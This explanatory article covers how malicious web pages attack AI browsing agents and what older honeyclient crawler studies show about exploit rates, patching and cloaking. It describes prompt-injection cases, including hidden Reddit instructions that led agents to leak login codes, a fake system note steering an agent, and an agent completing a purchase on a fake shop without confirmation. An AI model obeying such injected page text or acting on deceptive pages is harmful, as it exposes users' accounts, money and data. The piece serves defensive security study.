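# Browsing Agents as Targets of Malicious Web Pages, and What Web-Crawler Security Research Teaches About Protecting Them

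## What is a browsing agent, and how can a web page attack it?

A browsing agent is an AI system that uses a browser to read web pages and act on them for a user. If the user asks it to renew a parking permit or find a cheaper internet plan, for example, the agent opens the sites, fills in the forms and clicks the buttons. Most of the pages it opens come from strangers, and it is often logged in to the user's email, shopping or bank accounts at the time. An attacker who controls one of those pages can target the browser software that runs the page or the language model that reads it.

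Until recently few people had such an assistant. In September 2026 OpenAI launched Dots, which work inside ChatGPT and can browse, send email and make purchases through accounts the user connects. At first only subscribers on a $100-a-month plan could use them, but on December 2 OpenAI extended them to the $20 plan, as Forlini (2026) reported in *OpenAI ramps up fight with Meta Muse*. More than 10 million people in the US and Canada set up accounts for Muse, Meta's competing assistant, in a month and a half, according to CNA's *Meta puts Muse agent at heart of AI strategy* (2026). That figure counts accounts, so it is only weak evidence of how much browsing these agents do.

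### The loop

*Atomicity for Agents* (Jiang, Liu and colleagues, 2026) describes the loop in which a browsing agent works. The program around the model, known as the harness, captures the current page and sends the capture to the model with the user's task. The model returns an action, such as clicking a button or typing into a field. The harness carries out the action on the live page, captures the result and sends it to the model again. The loop ends when the task is complete, the agent can get no further, or it decides to stop.

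The capture can be text, a screenshot or both. Text usually comes from the DOM, the browser's internal tree of everything on the page, or from the accessibility tree, a simplified version meant for screen readers. Iqbal (2026) explains in *What It Is, Not What It Says* that with text, the harness numbers every element and the model replies with something like "click 1582". An agent that works from screenshots gives a point on the screen instead.

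Capturing a page for the model loses much of the information about where its parts came from. Modern pages combine content from many sources. Iqbal cites measurements that found third parties, such as advertisers, on 92% of pages, and 66 of them on the median site among the top thousand. The browser keeps some track of who supplied each part, but the model gets one run of text or one picture, in which an advertisement and the shop's own checkout button look like the same kind of thing.

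### Whose browser it is

Browsing agents all run much the same loop, but in different browsers, and the browser largely determines what a successful attacker can reach.

Some agents run in the user's own browser. Google has made Chrome an agentic browser by building its Gemini model into it, and Google's *The new era of browsing* explains that the agent can sign in to sites with the browser's password manager if the user permits it. Such an agent has what security people call ambient authority, meaning it can get into an account simply because the browser is already logged in, even if the task doesn't involve that account. OpenAI also had an agentic browser, Atlas, but decided to close it after ten months, as Hale (2026) reported in *OpenAI shuts down its Atlas browser after not even a year*.

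According to MediaPost's *OpenAI Shutters Its Browser Amidst Major Changes* (2026), some of the Atlas features moved to a browser extension, an add-on to a browser the user already has. Since October 15, 2026, ChatGPT's extension for Chrome has been able to click, type and submit forms in open tabs. Rijo (2026), in *ChatGPT gains control of Chrome tabs to fill forms and send messages*, notes that the user is typically already signed in there. Such an extension is about as useful to an attacker as an agent built into the browser. Shapira, Gandhi and colleagues (2025), in *Mind the Web*, found that extension agents can reach the user's tabs and active sessions and, with the right permissions, local files.

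A hosted agent browses from a company's computers. Each of OpenAI's dots has its own computer, as *How we build safety, security, and privacy into dots* (OpenAI, 2026) describes, so malicious code that breaks the browser reaches OpenAI's machine and not the user's laptop. Hosting also used to mean that the agent had few logins, but *Dots opens up* (Ortiz, 2026) reports that dots can now sign in to websites through a password manager. The user approves each login, and with the manager 1Password the model never sees the password. The dot then stays signed in until the session expires or the user clears the cookies, according to *ChatGPT dots can now sign in to websites for you* (Xcelcor, 2026). Hiding the password is worth doing, but it doesn't help much against an attacker who can steer the agent's next click, because the session is already open.

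A malicious page can do the least harm through a retrieval crawler, which fetches pages so that a chatbot can answer questions from them. *The Attack and Defense Landscape of Agentic AI* (Kim, Liu and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes retrieval tools, which collect information, from execution tools, which change something. A pure crawler has only retrieval tools, and it normally carries none of the user's logins. Fetching a page can still leak data, because a web address can contain private information. *Architecting Security for Agentic Capabilities in Chrome* (Parker, 2025) identifies this risk, and Chrome responds by restricting model-generated addresses to known, public ones. Some crawlers also render pages in a server-side browser, a real browser that runs on a company's servers with no person watching, and malicious code can attack it like any other browser.

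Developers often use a mixture of these. Browser Use, a popular open-source agent, starts a fresh browser on the user's machine. It begins with no cookies or saved passwords, but Shapira and colleagues note that it still has access to local files.

### How a browser protects its user

Browsers have had to withstand hostile pages for decades, and Chrome's defences are unusually well documented. When a page opens, Chrome runs its code in a renderer process, which is therefore the first part of the browser that attackers hit. The *Site Isolation Design Document* from Chromium, the open-source project on which Chrome is based, explains that this process doesn't need direct access to the disk, the network or devices, so Chrome can confine it to a browser sandbox. The sandbox is a set of operating-system limits that keep a compromised renderer from reaching the rest of the machine. An attacker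 who breaks the renderer can run code there, but generally needs a second flaw to get at the user's files.

Browsers also need the same-origin policy, the rule that one website's code may not read another website's data, because the sandbox alone does not keep websites apart. The policy stops a script on a recipe page from reading the webmail in the next tab. But an agent that reads the webmail and then types into the recipe page can carry the data across itself. *Same-Origin Policy for Agentic Browsers* (Wang, Chen and colleagues, 2026) examines this possibility.

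For a long time, Chrome relied on the renderer process to enforce the same-origin policy when two sites shared a process, which fails once an attacker controls the renderer. Site isolation gives each website its own renderer process, and Chrome has applied it to all sites on desktop since version 67. A separate, more privileged browser process decides which cookies, stored data and saved passwords each renderer may have. Chromium's *Threat Model And Defenses Against Compromised Renderers* assumes that the attacker already runs native code in the renderer and can forge messages to the rest of the browser. Even then, the attacker should not be able to read another site's cookies or passwords. On Android, only some sites get their own process because phones have less memory.

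All of this software has flaws, so updates matter too. Chromium's code is public, so attackers can study a fix before every user has received it. The time between a fix becoming public and a given browser receiving it is called the patch gap. A flaw that has a patch but remains on machines that have not been updated is an n-day, while a zero-day has no patch yet. On September 8, 2026, Chrome moved from a release every four weeks to one every two. *Fresher features, faster fixes* (Mason and Ravichandran, 2026) gives a smaller patch gap as one reason, and adds that automated AI tools and bug reports are producing more fixes to ship. An agent benefits from the faster releases only if someone updates the browser it uses.

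The last defence is the user. Browsers block pop-ups until the user interacts with the page, ask permission before a site can use the camera, and show the site's address at the top of the window. Iqbal observes that these checks assume the user performs each action and sees each page. An agent may browse while its user isn't watching.

### Three routes of attack

An exploit is code that uses a software flaw to make a program do what the attacker wants. Suppose an agent comparing sofas opens a small shop's page, and an advertisement there runs a script that corrupts the renderer's memory. The attacker's code now runs in that process. If the attacker also has a way out of the sandbox, opening the page can be enough to install software on the machine. This is called a drive-by download. A more cautious language model would not prevent it, because the model plays no part in the attack, which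 may be over before the harness has captured the page. The right defences are the sandbox, site isolation and installing browser updates promptly, and they protect an agent much as they protect a person.

Prompt injection targets the model, using text or images in a page that the model takes for instructions. Iqbal cites cases in which hidden instructions in Reddit posts and comments led deployed agents to leak users' one-time login codes. The attacker didn't need a software flaw, just the ability to post. Websites routinely strip code out of comments, but their filters let plain English through. The browser doesn't block the agent's resulting actions either, because the agent has permission to open the user's mail and type into a comment box. Parker, who works on Chrome's security team, calls prompt injection the primary new threat to agentic browsers, and describes an unrestricted agent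 that an attacker has taken over as "effectively a Site Isolation bypass".

In a deception attack, the agent keeps pursuing the user's task but is wrong about what it is looking at. In one test that Iqbal describes, researchers asked Comet, Perplexity's agentic browser, to buy an Apple Watch from a fake Walmart store. In some runs, it filled in the saved address and card details and completed the purchase within seconds, without asking for confirmation. A fake shop can deceive an agent without containing any instructions to an AI. An attacker might use the same method to get an agent to install a bogus update, type a password into a copied login form or approve a request for access.

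A page can also mislead an agent by changing during the seconds the model takes to choose an action. Jiang and colleagues give an example from the Forbes homepage, where an advertisement loads late and covers the spot the agent was about to click, so the click opens the advertiser's page. They define the flaw as follows. Let *c* be the state of the page when the agent looked at it, *u* its state when the action arrives, and Bind(*a*, *s*) the element or value that action *a* refers to in state *s*. The agent is vulnerable when *c* ≠ *u* and Bind(*a*, *c*) ≠ Bind(*a*, *u*), meaning that the page has changed and the same action now refers to something else. An attacker can cause this deliberately. If the user has set a price limit, for instance, a page can show a low price while the agent decides and a higher one when it presses the button.

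Injection and deception can overlap in practice. Shapira and colleagues wrote injections that pose as help with the user's task, such as a fake system note recommending another website "for a more complete analysis". Such a note is partly an order and partly a lie. The distinction is still useful because a filter that looks for instructions to the model may catch the note, but a well-made fake shop contains no such instructions.

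### The closest precedent: the honeyclient

Since about 2005, security researchers have used honeyclients, which are automated browsers, usually in virtual machines, that visit untrusted pages to see whether the pages attack them. Researchers built them because attackers had begun to target desktop programs. Firewalls did little to stop these attacks because the user's own browser fetched them. In *Open Source Honeyclient*, Kathy Wang counted more than 50 vulnerabilities in Internet Explorer within six months. To find the pages that exploited such flaws, researchers had to browse the web rather than wait for attacks to arrive.

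A typical honeyclient opens a page, waits, and checks the machine for changes that merely viewing a page should not cause, such as a new program or an altered system file. The operator then restores the virtual machine to a clean copy and sends it to the next address. Such crawls are the main source of figures on how many pages attack a browser as soon as it loads them.

A honeyclient and a browsing agent are similar targets for a hostile page. Both are real browsers that software controls, both may visit a great many pages, and often nobody is watching either. The main difference is what they hold. A honeyclient holds nothing of value, and its operator wipes it after use. An infection takes up a few minutes of the researcher's time and is, if anything, the result they hoped for. A browsing agent holds the user's logins and keeps its state between pages and often between days.

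Erasing an agent's memory after every page would remove much of what makes it useful. OpenAI's *Bringing dots to more people in ChatGPT* advertises that dots "learn what matters to you" and take on ongoing responsibilities, both of which require memory. But Kim and colleagues list memory poisoning among the risks of persistent memory, in which an attacker plants instructions or false information in the agent's memory, where they can affect later tasks. A malicious page that the agent reads on Monday could cause harm during an unrelated task on Friday.

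Browsing agents and classic honeyclients are also vulnerable to different attacks. A classic honeyclient has no language model, so a page cannot persuade it to do anything, and it has no card details to enter into a fake shop. Its operators counted exploits, so their results help a good deal in estimating how often an agent's browser will encounter an exploit, but very little in estimating how often its model will encounter a prompt injection or a convincing lie.

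## How many pages did crawlers find attacking browsers?

Between 2005 and 2012, researchers at Microsoft, the University of Washington, Google and the security company Barracuda sent honeyclients through large parts of the web and counted the pages that attacked them. Their figures range from less than 0.1% of pages to about 10%, mostly because the teams visited different pages and used browsers of different ages. For ordinary pages and an unpatched browser, several of the estimates are near one page in a thousand. Patched browsers were much safer. In the spring of 2005, none of the attack pages Microsoft had collected could compromise a fully patched browser.

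### How a crawler recognises an attack

In *Automated Web Patrol with Strider HoneyMonkeys*, Wang, Beck and colleagues describe the black-box detection method they built into HoneyMonkey, a Microsoft crawler. HoneyMonkey detects attacks by checking what happens to the machine, without analyzing the page's code. This is simpler than looking for known exploits, as an antivirus program does, because that approach would require someone to write a detector for each flaw. It would also miss any attack that used a new flaw.

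HoneyMonkey opens a page in Internet Explorer and waits about two minutes, because some attacks are slow to start. It clicks nothing, not even a dialog box that offers to install software. Meanwhile a monitoring tool records every file that changes, every process the browser starts and every edit to the registry, the database where Windows keeps its settings. A browser normally writes only to a few folders of its own, such as its cache. If a program file or registry entry appears anywhere else, the page must have exploited a flaw, because HoneyMonkey never accepts an installation.

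The same test works for both known and unknown flaws. To find zero-days, the researchers only had to run it on a fully patched machine, where no known exploit should succeed.

HoneyMonkey's black-box detection cannot detect an exploit that makes no lasting change to the machine, as Wang and colleagues acknowledge. This mattered little for desktop computers in 2005, because most spyware had to write itself to disk to survive a restart. It matters more for browsing agents, because an attacker may only want the agent's open login session and could copy it without installing anything. Some pages also recognise crawlers and do not attack them. For both reasons, the counts below are minimums.

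### From suspicious pages to zero-days

HoneyMonkey worked in three stages. In the first, each virtual machine opened up to ten pages at once in an unpatched copy of Windows XP to get through a long list quickly. If nothing changed, HoneyMonkey cleared the whole batch. If something did, it opened each page again in a separate virtual machine to find the page responsible.

HoneyMonkey passed the attacking pages to machines that opened them one at a time and traced their redirects. Many of these pages contained no exploit themselves. They attracted visitors, often with pornography, and redirected them to another site that specialised in exploiting browsers. HoneyMonkey also visited every address in the redirect chains, which showed which sites were sending visitors to which others.

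In the last stage, fully or almost fully patched machines kept revisiting the known attack pages. An infection there meant that attackers were using a zero-day or a flaw that Microsoft had only just fixed.

The researchers first tested 16,190 addresses that they expected to include attack pages. They gathered the addresses from searches for known spyware sites, from blocklists, and from links on attack pages they had already found. Of these, 207 (1.28%) attacked the unpatched machines. Tracing the redirects raised the total to 752 attack pages on 288 sites.

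They then checked the million pages that users of a search engine clicked most, and 710 of them (0.071%, or about one in 1,400) attacked the browser. These pages were spread fairly evenly down the ranking, so more popular pages were no safer. The top 10,000 included 11 attack pages, where an even spread would put about seven. One supplier of exploits was behind 75 sites, most of them about celebrities, song lyrics, wallpapers, video game cheats or wrestling. Few people would have expected these sites to be dangerous. The two lists had only 17 attacking sites in common.

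### What patching was worth

Wang and colleagues tested the 752 attack pages from the suspicious list against machines with different updates:

| Windows XP machine | Attack pages that succeeded, of 752 |
|---|---|
| Service Pack 1, no further patches | 688 |
| Service Pack 2, no further patches | 204 |
| Service Pack 2, patched up to early 2005 | 17 |
| Service Pack 2, fully patched | 0 |

With the newer service pack (a large bundle of updates) installed, 70% fewer pages attacked the browser successfully. A machine only a few months behind on updates was vulnerable to 17 pages, about 2% of the total.

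Attackers could have targeted more of the newer flaws, since exploit code for most of them was public. Wang and colleagues suggest several reasons why they didn't. New exploits take work to write and test, and some are unreliable. People who install patches promptly are also the most likely to notice an attack and report it. Most attackers kept using old exploits that worked and waited for the next easy one.

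In early July 2005, a flaw in a Windows component called javaprxy.dll was publicly known but had no patch, and Microsoft did not know whether anyone was exploiting it. Within two and a half hours of scanning, HoneyMonkey found a page that was, and it found another in the next hour. Over the next five days, 26 of the 752 pages switched to the new exploit. Of those, 25 sent their visitors to the same site, which the researchers had not seen before, so a single supplier had in effect upgraded all 25 at once.

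Microsoft then released a patch. Starting a day later, another 53 pages adopted the exploit within six days, all of them through one established supplier. More pages took up the exploit in the week after the fix than in the days HoneyMonkey had watched before it. By then every attack using it was an n-day, and prompt updating would have stopped it. This was one flaw and a few dozen pages, but it illustrates why the patch gap matters for an agent's browser. The browser remains exposed until it receives the patch, and the patch's release may increase the danger in the meantime.

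### What saying yes cost

HoneyMonkey never clicked on prompts, so it in effect refused them all. *A Crawler-based Study of Spyware on the Web*, by Moshchuk, Bragin and colleagues, also tested a browser that accepted every prompt. This may be the most useful experiment of the period for browsing agents.

The University of Washington team collected 45,000 pages in May 2005. They took 5,000 from each of eight topics, including games, music, news, children's sites and pirated software, and 5,000 from sites they reached by following links at random. They opened the pages in Internet Explorer 6 on a virtual machine running Windows XP with no service packs. If a page started a process, wrote outside the browser's folders, changed a sensitive setting or crashed the machine, they scanned the machine with a commercial anti-spyware tool. They counted only pages that installed recognisable spyware.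 Some attacks ran on a timer, so the team ran the virtual machine's clock at fifteen times normal speed.

They ran this test with two versions of the browser. One behaved as if its user said yes whenever Internet Explorer asked for permission to install or run something. The other behaved as if the user always said no, so an infection there meant that the page had exploited a flaw.

In May, 690 pages (1.5%) infected the browser set to answer no to prompts, and 2,675 (5.9%) infected the one set to answer yes. In October, the team opened 45,000 new pages chosen in the same way, and the numbers fell to 92 (0.2%) and 186 (0.4%). Moshchuk and colleagues could not establish why, but they thought that anti-spyware tools, automatic Windows updates and lawsuits against spyware distributors had probably all helped.

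Saying yes increased infections most on sites that offered pirated software. Of the 5,000 pages in that category in May, 2 (0.04%) infected the browser that refused, while 1,451 (29%) infected the one that agreed. The operators of those sites hardly needed exploits, because a request was enough. The gap was smaller among the new pirate pages in October, when 68 infected the browser that refused and 139 infected the one that agreed. In the games category in May, saying yes led to no more infections than refusing, because almost every attack there used a flaw.

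In October, the team revisited the pages from May. Of the 690 that had exploited a flaw, only 37 still infected the browser that refused permission. But 1,548 pages still infected the browser that granted permission, down from 2,675. If the infections that needed no permission are subtracted from both totals, the pages that relied on consent declined by only about a quarter, while those that relied on exploits declined by 95%. The subtraction is rough because some pages behaved differently between visits, and a few sites could have driven the result. Still, it makes sense that attacks that rely on consent would last longer, since no patch removes them.

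A test of Firefox on another 45,000 pages supported the same conclusion. None of the pages exploited a flaw in the browser, which few people used at the time, but 36 infected it when the crawler accepted their prompts. Scripts on these pages checked which browser was visiting. They offered Internet Explorer an ActiveX component, a type of add-on program that only it could run, and other browsers a Java program that asked the user to trust it.

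Current browsers no longer show these particular prompts, so the 29% figure does not apply to agents. But an agent that clicks "OK" on whatever stands between it and its task still behaves like the browser that accepted the prompts, and a fully patched browser would not protect it from a bogus update that it had agreed to install.

### Google's billions of pages

Google already had copies of most of the web for its search engine, so it could look for attacks on a larger scale than any university could. But even Google couldn't open billions of pages in virtual machines. *The Ghost In The Browser*, by Provos, McNamee and colleagues, describes how the company narrowed down which pages to open over twelve months from March 2006.

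Software first searched the stored copies for suspicious features, such as heavily scrambled JavaScript or an iframe (a frame that loads another page inside the current one) pointing to a host known for malware. This reduced several billion pages to a few million. Google then opened about 4.5 million of them in Internet Explorer in virtual machines, watched for new processes and changes to files and the registry, and scanned everything the browser downloaded with antivirus programs. About 450,000 pages installed malware without the user's consent. Another 700,000 looked malicious, but the researchers were less sure of them.

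That makes 10% of the pages that Google opened, but the press mistook it for 10% of the web. Digital Trends ran the headline *One in Ten Web Pages Malicious, Says Google*, although its article mentioned the billions of pages that Google had started from. Google (2007) corrected the mistake on its new security blog in May, citing a sample-based analysis that put the share of malicious pages at roughly 0.1%.

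The system quickly grew to filter about a billion pages a day, according to *All Your iFRAMEs Point to Us* (Provos, Mavrommatis and colleagues, 2008), which covers the first ten months of 2007. By then a machine-learning system scored each page, and the researchers opened pages that scored above a threshold in virtual machines. They chose a threshold that let through about one harmless page in a thousand. This gave them about a million pages to open each day, as many as the virtual machines could handle, but the filter caught only about 60% of the malicious pages.

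The researchers opened each selected page for about two minutes in an unpatched copy of Internet Explorer. They called it malicious only if the machine changed in suspicious ways and at least one antivirus program flagged something the page had sent. Over the ten months they checked 66.5 million addresses and found 3.4 million malicious ones on about 182,000 sites. Another 3.39 million changed the machine but sent nothing that an antivirus program flagged, and the researchers listed these separately as suspicious.

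These figures don't measure how often a person would meet such a page, so the team also looked at what people searched for. On average, about 1.3% of queries returned at least one page that Google had labelled malicious, and the share was rising. Unlike a plain count of pages, this figure reflects what people look for, though they may not click the malicious link. If a results page held ten links and seldom more than one malicious one, then about 0.13% of the links were malicious, close to Google's estimate for the web as a whole.

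Popular pages were again affected. Of the million addresses that appeared most often in Google's results, about 6,000 (0.6%) belonged to sites that had been malicious at some point during the study. The highest of these ranked 1,588th.

### How attacks reached ordinary sites

According to Google, the owners of attacking sites usually did not know about the attacks. Attackers had put their code on the owners' pages, and Provos and colleagues found four ways they did this.

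Attackers could break into the server. In one example, they added two invisible frames to the copyright notice of a web forum, so every page of the forum attacked its visitors. A single visit left more than 50 malicious programs running on the test machine. Outdated server software made these break-ins easier. In the 2008 study, Provos and colleagues found that 38% of the attacking sites that ran Apache, a common web server program, reported an outdated version with known flaws.

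Attackers often didn't need to break into sites that accepted posts from the public. Some message boards let visitors post raw HTML, and attackers used scripts to add thousands of posts containing malicious frames. One site that hosted online polls allowed only limited HTML, but an attacker still posted a scrambled script that redirected visitors.

Site owners also let attackers in through widgets, small features that run another company's code. One free visitor counter had worked normally since 2002, but in 2006 it began to attack everyone who opened a page that displayed it. A group called iframemoney.org even paid some site owners $7 for every 10,000 visitors they exposed to attacks.

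Advertising gave attackers disproportionate reach. Only 2% of the attacking sites in the 2008 study delivered malware through advertisements, but those sites made up 12% of the malicious search results once Provos and colleagues weighted each site by how often it appeared, because advertisements run on popular sites. Advertisements are also hard to monitor, because advertising companies resell space to one another. In half of the cases that involved advertisements, the browser passed through more than six redirects before it reached the malware. One Dutch radio station had no practical way of checking the chain behind a banner on its website, which led from a German advertising company to an American one, then to two more addresses in the Netherlands and finally to an exploit site in Austria.

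These findings are also relevant to prompt injection, although nobody was looking for it in 2007. Comments, widgets and advertisements still let strangers put content on a respectable page, and an injection needs only plain text. Restricting an agent to reputable sites would therefore be a weak defence, much as avoiding adult sites was for a person. Adult pages were riskier in Google's random sample, with a rate of about 0.24% against as little as 0.018% in other categories, but they made up only a small part of all the malicious pages Google found.

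### Popular sites in 2012

Most of these crawls ran within about two years of each other. *Quantifying Maliciousness in Alexa Top-Ranked Domains* (Royal, 2012) gives a later figure. Every day in February and May 2012, Royal's system at Barracuda Labs opened the home pages of the top 25,000 sites in the popularity ranking that the company Alexa then published.

The virtual machine was easy to attack. According to the slides for a later talk by Royal, it ran Windows XP with Service Pack 2 and no later patches, Internet Explorer 6, and old versions of Flash, Java and Acrobat Reader. The system monitored network traffic instead of files and raised an alarm if a site pushed a program onto the machine. Royal then confirmed each case by hand.

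In February, 58 of the 25,000 sites attacked visitors at least once, and in May, 39 did. Advertising networks delivered 18 of the May attacks, fewer than Royal expected, and the other 21 sites had been hacked. Almost nine in ten of the May attacks included a Java exploit, so attackers were now targeting the Java plugin more than the browser itself.

Most of the sites recovered quickly. The average attack in May lasted about 36 hours, so on a typical day only about two of the 25,000 sites were attacking visitors (39 sites × 1.5 days ÷ 31 days). About one in 13,000 visits to a randomly chosen home page would have met an attack. But the sites had very large audiences, and Royal estimated that they exposed 10.5 million people to attacks in February.

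He also estimated how many of those people the attacks had infected. About 51% of users ran Windows with Internet Explorer or Firefox, 73% of users had Java, and 42% of those had a vulnerable version. Multiplying the three gives 15.6%, or about 1.6 million people. The calculation assumes the three figures are independent, which they probably weren't. But Royal notes in the slides that attackers' own control panels showed similar success rates, of 12% to 17%. So roughly five out of six attacks failed, even against the ordinary and often outdated computers of 2012.

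### Why the percentages differ

Capture-HPC, a free honeyclient described in Honeynet Project's *Know Your Enemy*, also watches for changes to files, processes and the registry. Grimes (2007) reported in *The NZ Honeypot Project* that Capture-HPC's New Zealand developers had found 306 malicious pages among more than 300,000 in a smaller, three-week crawl.

| Crawl | Pages visited | Attacking / visited | Share |
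|---|---|---|---|
| Wang and colleagues, 2005 | Suspicious pages | 207 / 16,190 | 1.28% |
| Wang and colleagues, 2005 | Most-clicked search results | 710 / 1,000,000 | 0.071% |
| Moshchuk and colleagues, May 2005, says no | Eight topics and random sites | 690 / 45,000 | 1.5% |
| Moshchuk and colleagues, May 2005, says yes | The same pages | 2,675 / 45,000 | 5.9% |
| Moshchuk and colleagues, October 2005, says no | New pages, chosen the same way | 92 / 45,000 | 0.2% |
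| Moshchuk and colleagues, October 2005, says yes | The same new pages | 186 / 45,000 | 0.4% |
| Provos and colleagues, 2006–07 | Pages that a filter found suspicious | 450,000 / 4.5 million | 10% |
| Google, 2007 | Sample of the web, size not given | – | about 0.1% |
| Grimes, 2007 | Mixed list | 306 / over 300,000 | about 0.1% |
| Provos and colleagues, January–October 2007 | Mostly pages that a filter found suspicious | 3.4 million / 66.5 million | 5.1% |
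| Royal, February 2012 | Home pages of popular sites, daily | 58 / 25,000 sites | 0.23% in a month |
| Royal, May 2012 | Home pages of popular sites, daily | 39 / 25,000 sites | 0.16% in a month |

The largest percentages come from lists that had already been filtered for suspicious pages. A better filter would have raised Google's 10% even if the web contained no more attacks. Only the rows for popular pages, the Google sample and perhaps the New Zealand crawl approximate ordinary browsing. Moshchuk and colleagues found a similar rate when they visited random sites in May, where 6 of 5,000 pages (0.12%) infected a browser set to decline prompts. Six pages is a small count, and the teams defined an attack differently, so some of the agreement is luck, but the order of magnitude is probably right.

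The 0.1% figure holds only for badly maintained browsers of the time, though. Most of the teams deliberately left their browsers unpatched to catch as many attacks as possible, and Internet Explorer 6 was more than ten years old when Royal used it. Applying the figure to a current, patched browser would greatly overstate the risk from exploits. In the HoneyMonkey test, a machine only a few months out of date had about 98% fewer successful attacks than the oldest one.

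The figures also cover different lengths of time. Royal's percentages include every site that attacked at any point in a month, and Google's 0.6% of popular results covers ten months, whereas the HoneyMonkey figure comes from a single pass. A longer study finds more malicious sites even if the danger of any one visit stays the same.

The attacks were also concentrated on a few sites, so a page count can be less reliable than it looks. The 2,675 pages that infected the browser that accepted prompts in May 2005 were on just 46 domains. Of the 690 pages that used exploits, 500 were games pages on three domains. If the crawl had missed those three, the share of pages with exploits would have been about 0.4% instead of 1.5%. The decline between May and October is also smaller when counted by domain. For the browser that accepted prompts, infectious pages fell by 93%, but infectious domains only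 halved, from 46 to 23.

Because of this clustering, the risks from opening twenty pages on one site are not independent. In about half of the infectious domains of May 2005, at least half of the pages attacked, so an agent visiting one of those domains would usually have met an attack within the first page or two. The number of different sites an agent visits is therefore a better guide to its exposure than the number of pages. Advertising is the exception, since every page view can bring in a new advertisement from a company that neither the agent nor the site's owner has chosen.

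## How do malicious pages hide from crawlers, and what does that mean for agents?

The early crawls undercounted attacks because some pages attack people but show crawlers harmless content, a practice known as cloaking. In 2010, Google's crawler detected no attack on almost half of the sites that Google identified as malicious. Cloaking also makes it less useful to scan a page before a browsing agent opens it. A page that can recognise a crawler may also recognise an agent, and can then either leave the agent alone or attack only the agent.

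### The evasions Microsoft expected

HoneyMonkey was already well known when Microsoft published its results, and Wang and colleagues expected attackers to start avoiding it. They listed the likely evasion methods and a response to each. Most responses relied on the fact that an attacker who hides from crawlers usually loses some victims too.

A malicious page could check the visitor's network address and withhold its attack if the address belonged to Microsoft. The team planned to run the HoneyMonkey crawler through several ordinary internet providers that assign changing addresses. To avoid the crawler, an attacker would then have to block all of those providers' customers, and the ten largest American providers served over 62% of the country's internet users.

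A page could also test for a human, such as by attacking only after someone clicked "OK" in a dialog box. HoneyMonkey never clicked, so the team expected to have to program it to handle such boxes. They thought a CAPTCHA, a puzzle meant to be hard for software, would make visitors suspicious because few harmless sites used one. That was reasonable in 2005, but CAPTCHAs are now common.

Some operations run unusually slowly in a virtual machine, so a page's attack code could time them and stop if the results suggested it was running in one. In response, the team built a version of HoneyMonkey that ran on ordinary computers and could restore them after an attack. The team could then detect such pages by checking whether they attacked the ordinary computer but not the virtual machine.

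An attacker could wait until HoneyMonkey's two minutes on the page were up, but many people would have left by then. The attacker could also target only one visit in every *N*. A crawler would then need many visits to catch the page, but the page would infect only 1/*N* as many people. Wang and colleagues considered this trade-off acceptable.

These arguments hold only if attackers have trouble telling crawlers from people. An attacker with an accurate list of crawler addresses can hide a page from crawlers and lose almost no victims.

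### Honeyclients under attack

Kapravelos, Cova and colleagues tested many of these ideas in *Escape from Monkey Island* (2011). They ran four honeyclients, including Capture-HPC, on virtual machines with a vulnerable version of Internet Explorer 7. All four detected a plain exploit. The researchers then added eight evasions to it, one at a time.

Five of the eight evasions defeated all four honeyclients, and every honeyclient missed at least six. Checking for a virtual machine, looking for the honeyclient's own files, and briefly delaying the attack worked every time. The delay worked because none of the honeyclients waited more than 30 seconds. Another successful evasion checked the referrer, the address a browser sends to show a site which page the visitor came from. The page attacked only visitors who came from an expected place, such as a search engine, and a honeyclient that opens addresses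 from a list sends no referrer.

The fifth was an attack that stayed in the browser's memory and made no lasting change to the machine. Wang and colleagues had already acknowledged that HoneyMonkey was weak against such attacks. The researchers used it to build a keylogger that sent the user's keystrokes out as ordinary web traffic.

The team also ran Capture-HPC on 33,557 addresses from spam, web crawls and public submissions, and it flagged 644. Wepawet, the team's own detector, which looks for malicious JavaScript instead of changes to the machine, flagged 9,230. Capture-HPC missed 8,835 of those, or 96%.

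Evasion explains only part of that gap, because a page can carry a real exploit for software that the honeyclient doesn't have. But 1,894 of the missed pages checked the referrer, and several hundred used timers or waited for mouse events. Harmless pages use both too, so some of these may not have been evasions. The researchers found no code that checked for a virtual machine, even though such checks had worked well in their own tests. Attackers seem to have preferred simpler checks. In two cases the malware probably evaded Capture-HPC by accident. One program rebooted the machine, and the other closed every command window, including the honeyclient's, before Capture-HPC could report what it had detected.

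### What Google's crawlers missed

*Trends in Circumventing Web-Malware Detection* (Rajab, Ballard and colleagues, 2011) used Google's data to measure how evasion changed over time. The data covered about 160 million pages from 8 million sites, collected between December 2006 and October 2010. The researchers ran one fixed version of Google's detection software on all of the stored pages, so that improvements to the software could not create a false trend.

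Besides virtual machines and antivirus programs, Google used an emulator, a program that imitates a browser and watches what a page's code tries to do. Pages could detect the emulator by browser fingerprinting, which means identifying a visitor's software from its quirks. Some pages unscrambled their attack code only if they found Internet Explorer quirks that an emulator might fail to copy. The scrambling also became much heavier. In early 2007, a typical attacking site made about 20 JavaScript function calls before its first exploit, and by December 2009 it made about 70,000.

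Other pages delivered malware only after a person acted. Rajab and colleagues opened 210,000 pages from sites that try to trick visitors into installing malware, such as a fake antivirus program, with and without simulated mouse clicks. Simulating clicks yielded 40% more malware. Google found one site of this kind in January 2007 and 4,230 in September 2010, but these were still only about 2% of the sites that distributed malware.

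Cloaking by network address was the most effective evasion, since a crawler can't detect an attack that the server never sends it. Google found cloaking servers by comparing what they sent to addresses known to be Google's with what they sent to addresses that weren't. It could then flag any page that loaded content from such a server, even if the page looked harmless to the crawler. In August 2009, more than 200,000 sites loaded content from servers that cloaked against Google.

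Google's records therefore show how many malicious sites it would have missed by relying on what its crawler saw. In 2007 and 2008, 7.21% of the sites it flagged had a bad reputation but no visible attack. The share rose to 36.5% in 2009 and 48.5% in 2010. Correcting a count of visible attacks for this means multiplying it by 1 / (1 − 0.0721), or about 1.08, for 2007 and 2008, and by 1 / (1 − 0.485), or about 1.94, for 2010. This kind of hiding hardly affects Google's counts from 2007, but a similar crawl three years later would have found only about half of the known sites. Royal's 2012 crawl of popular sites came after the increase and may have missed many malicious sites.

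Part of the increase came from Google getting better at finding servers that cloaked. If anything, the corrections are too small, because they leave out sites that fooled every detector.

Attackers also responded to reputation checks by changing domains. The median time Google observed a malware domain fell from over a month in 2007–2009 to a week in July 2010 and two hours that October. The last figure is probably too low because the sample ended on October 12, leaving new domains little time to reappear. Still, a reputation list that takes a day to update is little use against a domain that lasts a week or less.

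### Cloaking as a product

Attackers can buy cloaking software instead of developing it themselves. For *Cloak of Visibility* (2016), Invernizzi, Thomas and colleagues, most of them at Google, bought the ten cloaking packages discussed most on underground forums. The packages cost between $167 and $13,188.

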